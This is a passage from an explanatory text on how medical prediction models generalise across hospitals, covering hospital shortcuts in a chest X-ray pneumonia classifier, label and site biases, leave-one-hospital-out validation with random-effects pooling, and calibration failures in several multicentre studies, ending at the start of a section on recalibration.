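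### Why the pooled score was so high

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect that the network also used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

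Training rewards a network for using such clues, because it adjusts the network to reduce a penalty that is larger when the network gave the recorded label a lower probability. About 10% of the pooled images had a pneumonia label. A network that recognised only the hospital, and predicted 34.2% for every Mount Sinai image and 1.2% for every NIH image, would have a penalty about a third lower than one that predicted 10% for every image. It could do this without using any information from the lungs, and a token in the corner of an image is easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lungs.

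The same shortcut also raises AUROC on the pooled test set, because most of the patient pairs that AUROC is computed from come from different hospitals. The shares below are calculated from the size of each test set and the pneumonia prevalence at each hospital.

| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Correct if the model always ranks Mount Sinai higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | 100% |
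| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 80.5% (AUROC at Mount Sinai) |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 73.3% (AUROC at NIH) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0% |

The weighted average is 0.93, the same as the reported score. Recognising the hospital is therefore enough to explain the whole gap between the pooled score and the scores at each hospital. Zech and colleagues also ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

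When all the patients come from one new hospital, recognising the hospital cannot help a classifier rank them. It can make the ranking worse if some images get higher scores because they resemble Mount Sinai's.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The third column shows the AUROC of predicting pneumonia using only the hospital, calculated from the prevalences.

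| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Pooled test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the pooled hospitals, the pooled test score matched the score at Indiana almost exactly. As the difference in prevalence grew, the pooled score rose and the score at Indiana fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlapped. Prevalence differed even more in the full real data, yet the model trained on all of it had the highest score at Indiana, 0.815. Pooling hospitals may therefore still produce a better model, even when the pooled score overstates its performance.

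Calibration worsened more than ranking. When Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against observed risk, the slope was 0.047 for the model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the model trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. Slopes that extreme suggest they fitted a straight line to the plotted risks, not the logistic regression described in the first section. If so, a difference of 10 percentage points in predicted risk at NIH corresponded to a difference of only about half a point in the observed pneumonia rate.

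### Labels from radiologists' reports

Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate came from radiology reports, not from a test for the disease. The researchers labelled 405 of the 42,396 reports by hand for pneumonia and other findings. They then trained a simple regression on the words and two-word phrases in those reports, and used it to label the rest. NIH's labels came from a different program, which parsed each sentence and applied handwritten rules. At Indiana, people read the reports and assigned the labels.

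The Mount Sinai method also used a broader definition, counting pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility. Radiologists differ in how readily they do that, so a hospital whose radiologists often write that they cannot exclude pneumonia will have more positive labels than one whose radiologists rarely do.

Mount Sinai's patients were probably also sicker. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues think either sicker patients or labeling errors could produce a large difference, but they cannot separate the two with their data. For example, if Mount Sinai's labels caught 95% of true cases and wrongly marked 19% of other patients, a true rate of 20% would produce the recorded 34.2%.

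Labelling software can also misread a clear report. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of a patient with Hodgkin's lymphoma whose report found nothing to suggest pneumonia. The software marked pneumonia as present because the word appeared. Two radiologists who checked a sample of labels in two large public collections disagreed with many of them. The collections also label doubtful findings differently. Stanford's CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a category, while NIH's collection often records doubtful findings as a yes or a no.

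### What newer models encode

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four public collections of chest X-rays and tested them on the other three. A separate network could tell which collection an image came from almost perfectly. One design, DenseNet161, had an AUROC of 0.848 on Stanford images when trained at Stanford, but 0.561 on images from a Boston hospital. When trained on the Boston images, it scored 0.879 in Boston and 0.501 at Stanford, about the level of chance.

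Differences in labelling software cannot explain that drop, because the same program labelled both collections. The same design trained on Spanish images still had an AUROC of 0.814 at NIH, although a different program had labelled the Spanish reports. Results also depended on the network's design. One design trained in Boston scored 0.841 on the Spanish images and another scored 0.485. Differences in patients or labels should affect every design similarly, so the image processing is a more likely cause of the worst failures.

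Thresholds also transferred badly. Averaged over the findings, another of the Stanford models correctly ruled out a finding in 79% of patients without it at Stanford and 32% in Boston.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and reuse it without changing it. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which images each one placed closest together. For chest X-rays, two models shared on average fewer than one of an image's ten nearest neighbours. Their agreement depended more on the source collection and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings.

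Models built for microscope slides have similar problems. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the medical centre significantly influenced every model it covers.

A network's output can reveal which site an image came from even if the network has not been trained on medical images. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) examines a foundation model for brain scans using probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the site from a model's output. It applies the same probes to an untrained network and to the raw image, and the site was already predictable before training. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that a diagnostic model relies on the hospital. Showing that requires a test like Zech and colleagues' engineered cohorts, or an evaluation at a new hospital.

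### Removing the hospital from the image

One way to remove site information is to train a second network to identify the hospital from the first network's embedding, while training the first to make that harder. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) tried this in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* with unlabelled images from NIH and Stanford, then trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH's labels.

The opponent reduced a probe's accuracy at telling the two hospitals apart from 98.9% to 85.0%, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the average AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and results varied much more between training runs. On Stanford's images the average AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that test contained only eight pneumonia cases. Training on unlabelled images from both hospitals helped more clearly, raising the average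 AUROC on the RSNA images from 0.674 to 0.780 without the opponent.

Even the RSNA result gives little evidence about performance at a new hospital. The organisers of the RSNA collection drew its images from NIH's public collection and had radiologists relabel them, though Bouaziz and Chebouba treat it as data from a new hospital.

Bouaziz and Chebouba warn that removing site information can also remove signs of disease when the two are correlated. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data, 91% of images with a pneumonia label came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the rest. Even a perfect pneumonia detector's output would therefore reveal a good deal about which hospital took the image, so adversarial training that removed all hospital information would have to make the detector worse. Balancing prevalence between hospitals before training, as Zech and colleagues did in one cohort, avoids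 this conflict but discards many images.

Removing site information should work better when the site has no connection with disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used slides imaged on several scanners and found that most models grouped images by scanner instead of by specimen. An added training step made the embeddings vary less between scanners and improved predictions of EGFR status, which guides treatment for lung cancer. Changing scanners does not change the tissue on a slide, so this step was less likely to remove information about disease.

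*CIV-DG* (2026) reports better performance on chest X-rays with a method meant to remove hospital effects. Its evidence that the method removes them is a two-dimensional plot in which images from different hospitals mix evenly. Such a plot can mislead, as in the scanner study, where one foundation model looked unaffected when plotted but still benefited from the correction.

Few of these studies measure calibration. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a patient-record model trained to ignore differences in hospital practice had 29% less calibration error at a held-out hospital. For images, *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested seven calibration methods on eight medical models that combine images and text, and ranked the methods on internal and external data, including chest X-rays. A method's rank on internal data was a weak guide to its rank on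 external data, so a hospital can't choose a calibration method from the developer's results alone. Corrections for unfairness have a similar limit. Lab Manager describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which they worked at the training hospital, but the gaps between groups of patients reappeared at other hospitals.

Removing all information about the hospital would not make the predictions calibrated, because similar images would get the same probability at a hospital where a third of patients have pneumonia and at one where 1% do.

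### Auditing the dataset first

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a tool that looks for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call it G-AUDIT, and ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports its publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. The tool gives each recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or scanner, two scores:

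- Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known.
- Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image or record.

An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. Because disease changes the image, a network might predict the clinic by detecting the disease. To prevent this, the tool trains separate networks on patients with and without the disease.

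On 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year and the height and width of the original image had the highest combined scores, with a utility of about 0.05 and a detectability of 0.86 to 0.89. Image size is unrelated to cancer, but it can identify the camera or clinic. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.42 but a utility of zero.

The researchers then estimated how much a shortcut could hurt a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to images, made it as informative about the label as the real attribute, and trained a model. At test time they reversed the link between mark and label, and the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case for a real attribute, because a real attribute would rarely be so easy to detect and its link to the label would rarely reverse completely.

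Drenkow and colleagues did not test chest X-rays, but their tool would almost certainly have flagged the pneumonia data, since knowing the hospital removes about a third of the uncertainty about the label and a network can identify the hospital almost perfectly. However, the tool can check only attributes that someone recorded. By looking at the images, Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards and stored its images with the colours inverted. The tool also measures utility against the recorded label, so it can't show whether Mount Sinai had more pneumonia or applied the label more loosely.

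### When the hospital is useful information

Drenkow and colleagues add that an attribute with high scores may be a legitimate predictor, and that an expert has to decide whether it is. Doctors rightly consider where in the hospital a patient is. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. If that difference is real, a model that did not account for it would give less accurate probabilities in both places.

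Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result on biased labels implies that knowing the hospital improves predictions only if the true difference between hospitals is more than half the recorded one. For Mount Sinai and NIH, the true difference would have to exceed 16.5 percentage points among otherwise similar patients. Radiologists could check whether it does by reading a random sample of X-rays from both hospitals to the same standard.

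The model must also be used only where the link it learned between site and risk still holds. It may give an image from an unfamiliar hospital the risk of whichever training hospital the image resembles. The link can also change within a training hospital. If Mount Sinai started using the wards' scanners in its emergency department, a network that had learned to associate those scanners with pneumonia would overestimate the risk there.

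It is safer to leave the hospital out of the image model and adjust for it in a separate step that staff can see. Suppose a model trained on data with 5% pneumonia at each hospital estimates a patient's risk at 20%. If the true rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, and pneumonia looks the same at both, the earlier formula for a change in prevalence changes this estimate to 71% at Mount Sinai and 5% at NIH. Staff can update the adjustment when the rate changes, or omit it for a radiologist who already knows which ward the patient is on and would otherwise count that information twice.

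## Leave-one-hospital-out validation in two multicentre studies

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.93 on pooled test patients from those systems, but 0.82 at a third system. A developer with data from several hospitals can look for such a gap before approaching a new hospital, by leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing the model on it.

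### The procedure

Statisticians also call this method internal-external cross-validation, the name used in the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. With six hospitals, it works like this:

1. Set aside the first hospital's patients and build the model on the other five hospitals, repeating every step that uses the data, including the choice of predictors.
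2. Apply that model to the first hospital's patients and calculate its AUROC, calibration intercept and calibration slope there.
3. Do the same for each of the other hospitals, which gives six sets of results from six slightly different models.
4. Summarise the results, including how much they vary.
5. Build the final model on all the patients, as *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, recommends.

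The six results estimate how well a model built in this way performs at a hospital that contributed no data. The final model is never tested at a new hospital.

In a random split, every hospital has patients in both the training and the test data, so learning each hospital's habits raises a model's test score. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three centres. Accuracy was 93.0% when the training and test patients came from the same mix of centres, but averaged 76.7% when each centre was new to the model (89%, 80% and 61%). On real ECGs from several sources, *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) found that random splits consistently overestimated performance at new sources. Leaving a source out gave nearly unbiased but more variable estimates.

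Validation at a hospital outside the study is a harder test than leave-one-hospital-out validation, because hospitals in a multicentre study usually share a research team, a protocol and a definition of the outcome, and an outside hospital may share none of these. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of cardiovascular models, warns that leave-one-hospital-out validation can't guarantee performance in settings that the dataset does not include.

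### Pooling the hospitals' results

Some of the variation between hospitals' results is chance, because a hospital with few patients will often show a slope some way from its true one. A random-effects model separates the chance from the rest. It assumes that each hospital has its own true value and that these values scatter around an overall mean with standard deviation τ. Hospital j's measured value, θⱼ, differs from its true value by chance, with standard error sⱼ. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

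pooled value = Σ wⱼθⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = 1 / (sⱼ² + τ²)

Its standard error, SE, is 1 / √(Σ wⱼ). Larger hospitals get more weight, but the weights become more equal as τ grows.

To judge whether the hospitals differ by more than chance, statisticians measure each one's distance from the average in standard errors, then square and add the distances:

Q = Σ (θⱼ − m)² / sⱼ²

Here m is the average weighted by 1 / sⱼ². If k hospitals had the same true value, Q would be about k − 1. I² is the share of Q above that amount:

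I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or 0 if this is negative

I² is a proportion, so it does not show how far apart the hospitals are. The prediction interval does, because it estimates the range that should contain a new hospital's true value 95% of the time:

prediction interval = pooled value ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 for six hospitals, 4.30 for four and close to 2 for a large number. The ordinary confidence interval leaves out τ², so it describes only the average hospital. It narrows as hospitals join the study, but the prediction interval always extends at least about 2τ on each side.

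### Six Dutch hospitals

In early-onset fetal growth restriction, a fetus fails to grow as it should before 32 weeks of pregnancy, and doctors often have to deliver the baby early to prevent a stillbirth. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, Van de Meent, Bel and colleagues (2025) built a model to estimate, when the mother is admitted to hospital for monitoring, the chance that the baby will die or have a serious complication before going home. They used data on 1,453 pregnancies at six Dutch hospitals from 2012 to 2021, of which 560 (38.5%) had such an outcome.

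Hospital practice can affect both the label and the inputs. The two most common complications were chronic lung disease (303 babies) and culture-confirmed sepsis (267). Sepsis can only be confirmed if doctors take a culture, and the usual definition of the lung disease depends on how much oxygen or breathing support the baby is receiving. One of the 14 inputs is whether the mother received magnesium sulfate, which doctors give to prevent seizures or to protect the baby's brain before an early birth. Receiving it raises the predicted odds by about 70%, so a hospital that gives it more readily will get higher predictions. The hospitals also followed two different strategies for timing steroids before birth, which the data were originally collected to compare.

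When the researchers left out each hospital in turn and pooled the results, the AUROC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.85) and the calibration slope was 0.95 (0.86 to 1.05), both with an I² of 0%. The pooled calibration intercept was 0.04 (−0.42 to 0.50), close to the ideal of 0, but its I² was 83.4%. The model ranked patients about equally well everywhere, but its predictions were too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

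Van de Meent and colleagues trace most of this variation to one hospital, Groningen, and suggest that its small sample of 147 patients may explain the result. That explanation is weak because Q already allows for sample size: a small hospital has a large standard error, so a chance deviation there adds little to Q. An I² of 83.4% corresponds to a Q of about 30, whereas chance alone would give about 5. Zwolle had only 60 patients and did not stand out in the same way. Groningen's babies probably had these outcomes noticeably more or less often than the model predicted, whether because of their health, their care or the hospital's records.

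The researchers also report that I² fell to 0% when they repeated the analysis with only the three largest hospitals. That is reassuring for those three, but the analysis leaves out Groningen, which caused the variation, and a new hospital may resemble it. An I² of 0% is also weak evidence that hospitals are similar when there are so few of them. With six hospitals, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 75%, so the slopes and AUROCs may vary more than they seem to.

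The article gives no prediction interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the hospitals' sizes and the published I², which imply that the true intercepts vary with a standard deviation of about 0.37. The standard error of the pooled intercept is about 0.18, so the interval for a seventh hospital is 0.04 ± 2.78 × √(0.37² + 0.18²), or about −1.1 to 1.2. For a mother with a predicted risk of 40%, the confidence interval gives a real risk of 30% to 52% at the average hospital, while the prediction interval gives 18% to 69% at a new one. Doctors and parents would use the predicted risk to discuss whether to start active treatment, and the wider range applies at a hospital outside the study.

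### Four dialysis centres

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, studied 328 people on long-term haemodialysis at four centres in Guangdong, China. The label was a mismatch between a patient's prescription list and the medicines the patient was actually taking. Trained investigators, working mainly by interview, found at least one mismatch in 256 patients (78%). The model has three predictors: urban or rural residence, monthly income, and a questionnaire score for how strongly patients believe they need their medicines relative to their worries about them.

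The model's AUROC was 0.72 on the data used to build it. Correcting for overfitting with the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the same patients, gave an AUROC of 0.70 and a calibration slope of 0.87. With each centre held out in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.60 and the slope to 0.36. The bootstrap could not reveal this drop because each resample contains patients from all four centres.

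| Held-out centre | Patients | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 0.63 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| B | 100 | 0.79 | −0.75 | 1.28 |
| C | 70 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.06 |
| D | 77 | 0.77 | −2.87 | 1.99 |
| All held-out predictions together | 328 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The four slopes have a simple average of 0.89, which is close to ideal, but no centre had a slope near that value. At A and C, the predictions were only weakly related to who had a mismatch, and at D they were not extreme enough.

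For the last row, Lin and colleagues combined the held-out predictions into one dataset and calculated a single AUROC, intercept and slope, rather than averaging the centres or using a random-effects estimate. This makes the model look worse at ranking than it was within the centres, where the AUROCs averaged 0.66. If a centre has unusually few mismatches, the other three have more, so the model trained on them gives that centre's patients higher predictions. The pooled predictions then tend to rank patients from different centres in the wrong order. Pooling lowers the AUROC here, but it raised the AUROC of the pneumonia classifier because that model could identify the hospitals.

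The intercepts and slopes appear to come from the same fits, so they have to be interpreted together. The next table shows them applied to three predictions.

| Predicted chance of a mismatch | A | B | C | D | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 44% | 80% | 11% | 70% |
| 78% | 85% | 70% | 81% | 41% | 76% |
| 90% | 88% | 89% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The combined fit suggests that a predicted risk of 78% is almost exactly right, but at centre D the same prediction corresponds to a risk of about 41%.

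Even these results may be too favourable. The researchers chose the predictors and the shape of the questionnaire's effect using all 328 patients, so each held-out centre had already influenced the model, as they acknowledge.

Whether a patient had a given blood test also depended strongly on the centre, and only 285 patients had both of the tests that the researchers tried adding. Among those patients, adding the tests raised the AUROC across held-out centres from 0.58 to 0.60. The labels may also vary by centre, because the investigators checked the interviews against payment and dispensing records only when these were available, and no second assessor judged the cases independently.

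### How much of the spread is chance

Only 72 patients in the dialysis study had no mismatch, or about 18 per centre, and the precision of the results depends mainly on this group. A rough calculation gives each slope a standard error of about 0.4. A centre with a true slope of 1 would then have an estimated slope between 0.2 and 1.8 in 19 samples out of 20. The results for A and B could therefore be due to chance, but those for C and D probably are not.

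The AUROCs also differ between centres by more than chance would readily explain. If the 72 patients were spread evenly over the centres, a standard formula gives each AUROC a standard error of 0.05 to 0.08. Q is then about 14, compared with 3 expected by chance, and I² is nearly 80%. Chance would produce a spread this wide less than 1% of the time. With only four centres, though, the prediction interval for the AUROC at a fifth centre runs from about 0.1 to 0.98, so the study gives almost no indication of how well a model would discriminate there.

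Some summaries of calibration, such as the integrated calibration index (ICI), exaggerate a model's errors at small hospitals. The ICI is the average distance between a model's calibration curve and perfect calibration, ignoring direction. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, give the example of a model that is wrong by 1 percentage point at some level of risk. Small samples might put the error at +4 points or −2 points. Many such estimates average 1 point, but their absolute values average more, 2.5 points in this example.

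The researchers then tested one fixed model of death after a heart attack on random samples of different sizes. Its average ICI was 0.0130 with 500 patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. With 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have had an ICI of about 0.012. Ranking hospitals by ICI would therefore tend to put small ones last, and the same would happen to small ethnic groups in a fairness audit. The best of the proposed corrections shrinks the whole error curve until adding sampling noise would bring it back to its observed size. This reduced the average ICI for 500 patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067.

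The calibration intercept and slope do not have this bias. Chance can push them in either direction, so chance errors at different hospitals tend to cancel in the average. Chance still widens the spread between hospitals, which is why I² subtracts k − 1 from Q.

The number of patients needed depends on the question. An old rule of thumb is to have at least 100 patients in the smaller outcome group, and some statisticians have since proposed 200 for assessing calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a review of 78 validation studies in which 46% had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome and 68% did not report calibration. Each dialysis centre would have needed about 450 patients to include 100 who had no mismatch.

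Newer methods calculate the number of patients from the precision a study needs. For the Dutch model, van de Meent and colleagues found that 352 patients would be enough to measure the AUROC, 848 to compare average predicted and observed risk, and 1,816 to measure the calibration slope. Utrecht, the largest hospital, had 416 patients, about 160 of whom probably had the outcome. That satisfies the rule of thumb but is less than a quarter of the number needed for the slope. The researchers therefore present their hospital results only as an impression of how consistent the model is.

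### A calibration curve for every hospital

An intercept and a slope can miss errors that affect only part of the range of risk. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, extend random-effects pooling to the whole calibration curve and compare three methods:

- The first divides each hospital's patients into groups by predicted risk, then pools the matching groups across hospitals.
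- The second fits a smooth curve at each hospital, then pools the curves' heights at each of 100 levels of predicted risk. It gives a confidence interval and a prediction interval at every level.
- The third fits one model to all the patients, with a curve for each hospital that can depart from the average curve. Small hospitals borrow information from the others, which pulls their curves towards the average.

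The researchers applied the methods to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, using 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After they merged some very small hospitals, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across hospitals. All three average curves showed that the model underestimated risk, much like a single curve that ignored the hospitals. However, the methods differed considerably in how much variation they found between hospitals.

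In simulations, where the true curves were known, ignoring the hospitals gave considerably larger errors than the best methods. The second method, with smooth curves (splines), gave the most reliable prediction intervals. The third was best for individual hospitals unless each had 500 or more patients with the outcome and the true pattern was complex. Even the best prediction intervals were often too narrow, especially in small samples and at risks far from the average, so real hospitals may vary more than a published plot shows.

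Barreñada and colleagues advise against calling a model "well calibrated" based on the average curve, or at least ask researchers to specify that they mean only the average. If the average curve shows overestimation, a doctor might lower every prediction, even at a hospital where the model underestimates risk.

### Changing the database, the population or the label

Testing a model on a left-out hospital changes the patients, records and coding all at once, so a drop in performance can't be traced to any one of them. In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) varied the database, the population and the definition of the outcome separately. They used seven large healthcare databases, all converted to the same format, to predict nine conditions over the following year, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis.

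The three populations were people who had a healthcare visit in 2017, people who had a flu vaccine that year, and everyone in the database on 1 January. The outcome definitions were ones that different researchers might reasonably choose, such as any diagnosis code for the condition or only codes from a hospital stay. The researchers built 475 models and tested each one on every combination for the same condition. They based their main conclusions on the 237 models trained on datasets with at least 1,000 cases.

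Changing the population or the outcome definition within one database barely affected the AUROC but made calibration unstable. Changing the database made both the AUROC and calibration unstable and had the largest effect overall. Individual patients' predicted risks also varied widely between models that predicted the same condition.

The effect of the outcome definition fits the earlier arithmetic on label sensitivity, in which a hospital that coded fewer cases worsened a model's calibration but barely changed its AUROC. However, this experiment used only careful definitions, and the researchers caution that a very inaccurate one might affect the AUROC too. The same people could also be in more than one population within a database, which would make the models look more stable. Changing the database alters the patients, the meaning of the codes and the available predictors together, so the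 experiment cannot show how much of the largest effect comes from differences in recording.

### Can a model be "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue in their 2023 article that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A successful external validation shows how a model performed in one setting at one time, so they object to journals that require one for every new model. The requirement may also encourage developers to report only a setting where the model did well.

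Their clearest evidence of differences between places comes from testing a model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65 on average, so the model overestimated risk, but the prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, deaths might be less than a quarter of the predicted number or nearly double it. The calibration slope varied less, averaging 0.50 with an interval of 0.34 to 0.66, so the predictions would almost certainly be too extreme wherever the model was used.

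Differences in patients do not fully explain such failures. Across 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it only to 0.68, which recovered about a third of the drop. Measurements can also differ between clinicians. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours examined by 40 clinicians, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted.

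Researchers followed EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overprediction.

The main counterargument is that some models do transfer to new populations. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* compared disease risk scores trained on the health records of one national study with scores trained in another. For gout and for arthritis of the hip and knee, scores trained in the UK did not perform significantly worse in Estonia than scores trained there. But these comparisons concern how strongly a score is associated with disease,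 and a score can keep that association while the probabilities it predicts are wrong.

Predicted probabilities can also stay fairly accurate in new data. The model in *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality* predicts death among intensive-care patients with sepsis. On 23,824 stays in a different American database, it had an AUROC of 0.789, a calibration slope of 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) and an intercept of −0.20 (−0.24 to −0.16). With 4,305 deaths, the errors are clearly not due to chance, but they are modest. An intercept of −0.20 alone means that patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 17%. However, the new database covers many hospitals, so these figures are also averages and may hide hospitals like Groningen or centre D.

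A model's success at one hospital is also most informative about its performance at similar hospitals. In six groups of surgical patients, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that calibration worsened as the patients and outcomes became less like those in the training data. The study measured calibration with the ICI, so differences in sample size could account for part of the trend.

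Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results with little variation across dozens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, though not a guarantee. The two sides therefore disagree less than the title of the 2023 article suggests. Whether a model is safe to use at a new hospital depends on whether the prediction interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand. If the interval for the intercept ran from −0.2 to 0.2, a predicted risk of 20% would mean a real risk of 17% to 23%, which many doctors could accept. With the rough interval for the Dutch model, the real risk could be anywhere from 8% to 45%.

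## An intensive-care model moved to other hospitals and recalibrated

A hospital can often use a model trained on patients unlike its own if it corrects the predictions with its own data. A model used in Dutch intensive care units shows what goes wrong when a model is moved to other hospitals and how much a correction can fix.

### Three Dutch intensive care units

Pacmed Critical is a program that estimates the chance that a patient leaving intensive care will return there or die within seven days. Doctors use it to decide when to discharge patients, because discharging them too early can be dangerous and keeping them too long occupies a scarce bed. Three Dutch hospitals use it, each with a version trained on its own patients. Such training is slow and expensive, so Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) tested in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* whether one hospital's version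 would work at another. Some of the researchers worked for Pacmed, which sells the program.

The data covered 44,837 patients: 15,328 at Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC), 19,417 at OLVG, also in Amsterdam, and 10,092 at Maasstad in Rotterdam. The outcome occurred in 5.9%, 6.9% and 7.1% of patients, respectively. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted tree model with 52 inputs at each hospital, and a fourth on the pooled records of Maasstad and OLVG. They did not recalibrate any of the four, so that any errors would be visible. The table gives the AUROC on patients who were not in the models' training data.

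| Training hospital | Tested at Maasstad | Tested at OLVG | Tested at Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Maasstad and OLVG pooled | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

At Amsterdam UMC, the models from other hospitals scored 0.06 to 0.07 below the local one. Training a model on pooled data from two hospitals closed very little of that gap. The pooled model scored 0.006 higher than the better of the two single-hospital models, which is no more than the variation between random splits of the data.

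Most of the gap between the local and outside models came from heart-surgery patients, who make up about half of the patients at Amsterdam UMC and OLVG. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery. Among Amsterdam UMC's other patients, the local model had an AUROC of 0.681 and the outside models 0.661 to 0.669, a gap of only 0.01 to 0.02. The gap shrank because part of the local model's overall score came from ranking heart-surgery patients, who rarely return to intensive care, below everyone else. The local model's most important input was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, a blood marker of heart damage. That test probably identified the heart-surgery patients, since it dropped out of the top inputs when the researchers removed those patients.

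The average predictions show the same problem more clearly. These are for Amsterdam UMC:

| Patients | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | Local model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| All others | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 6.8% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The Maasstad model looks nearly right across all patients only because it predicted almost three times the real risk for heart-surgery patients and too little for the others. Even the local model, whose overall average was almost exact, overestimated risk for one group and underestimated it for the other.

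OLVG's surgeons mostly operate through small incisions, and each hospital has its own strict protocol for admitting and discharging heart-surgery patients. Dam and colleagues think these differences may explain the results. If so, the label partly reflects the discharge protocol, as it did for the long stays after aortic repair.

### Repairs in order of the data they need

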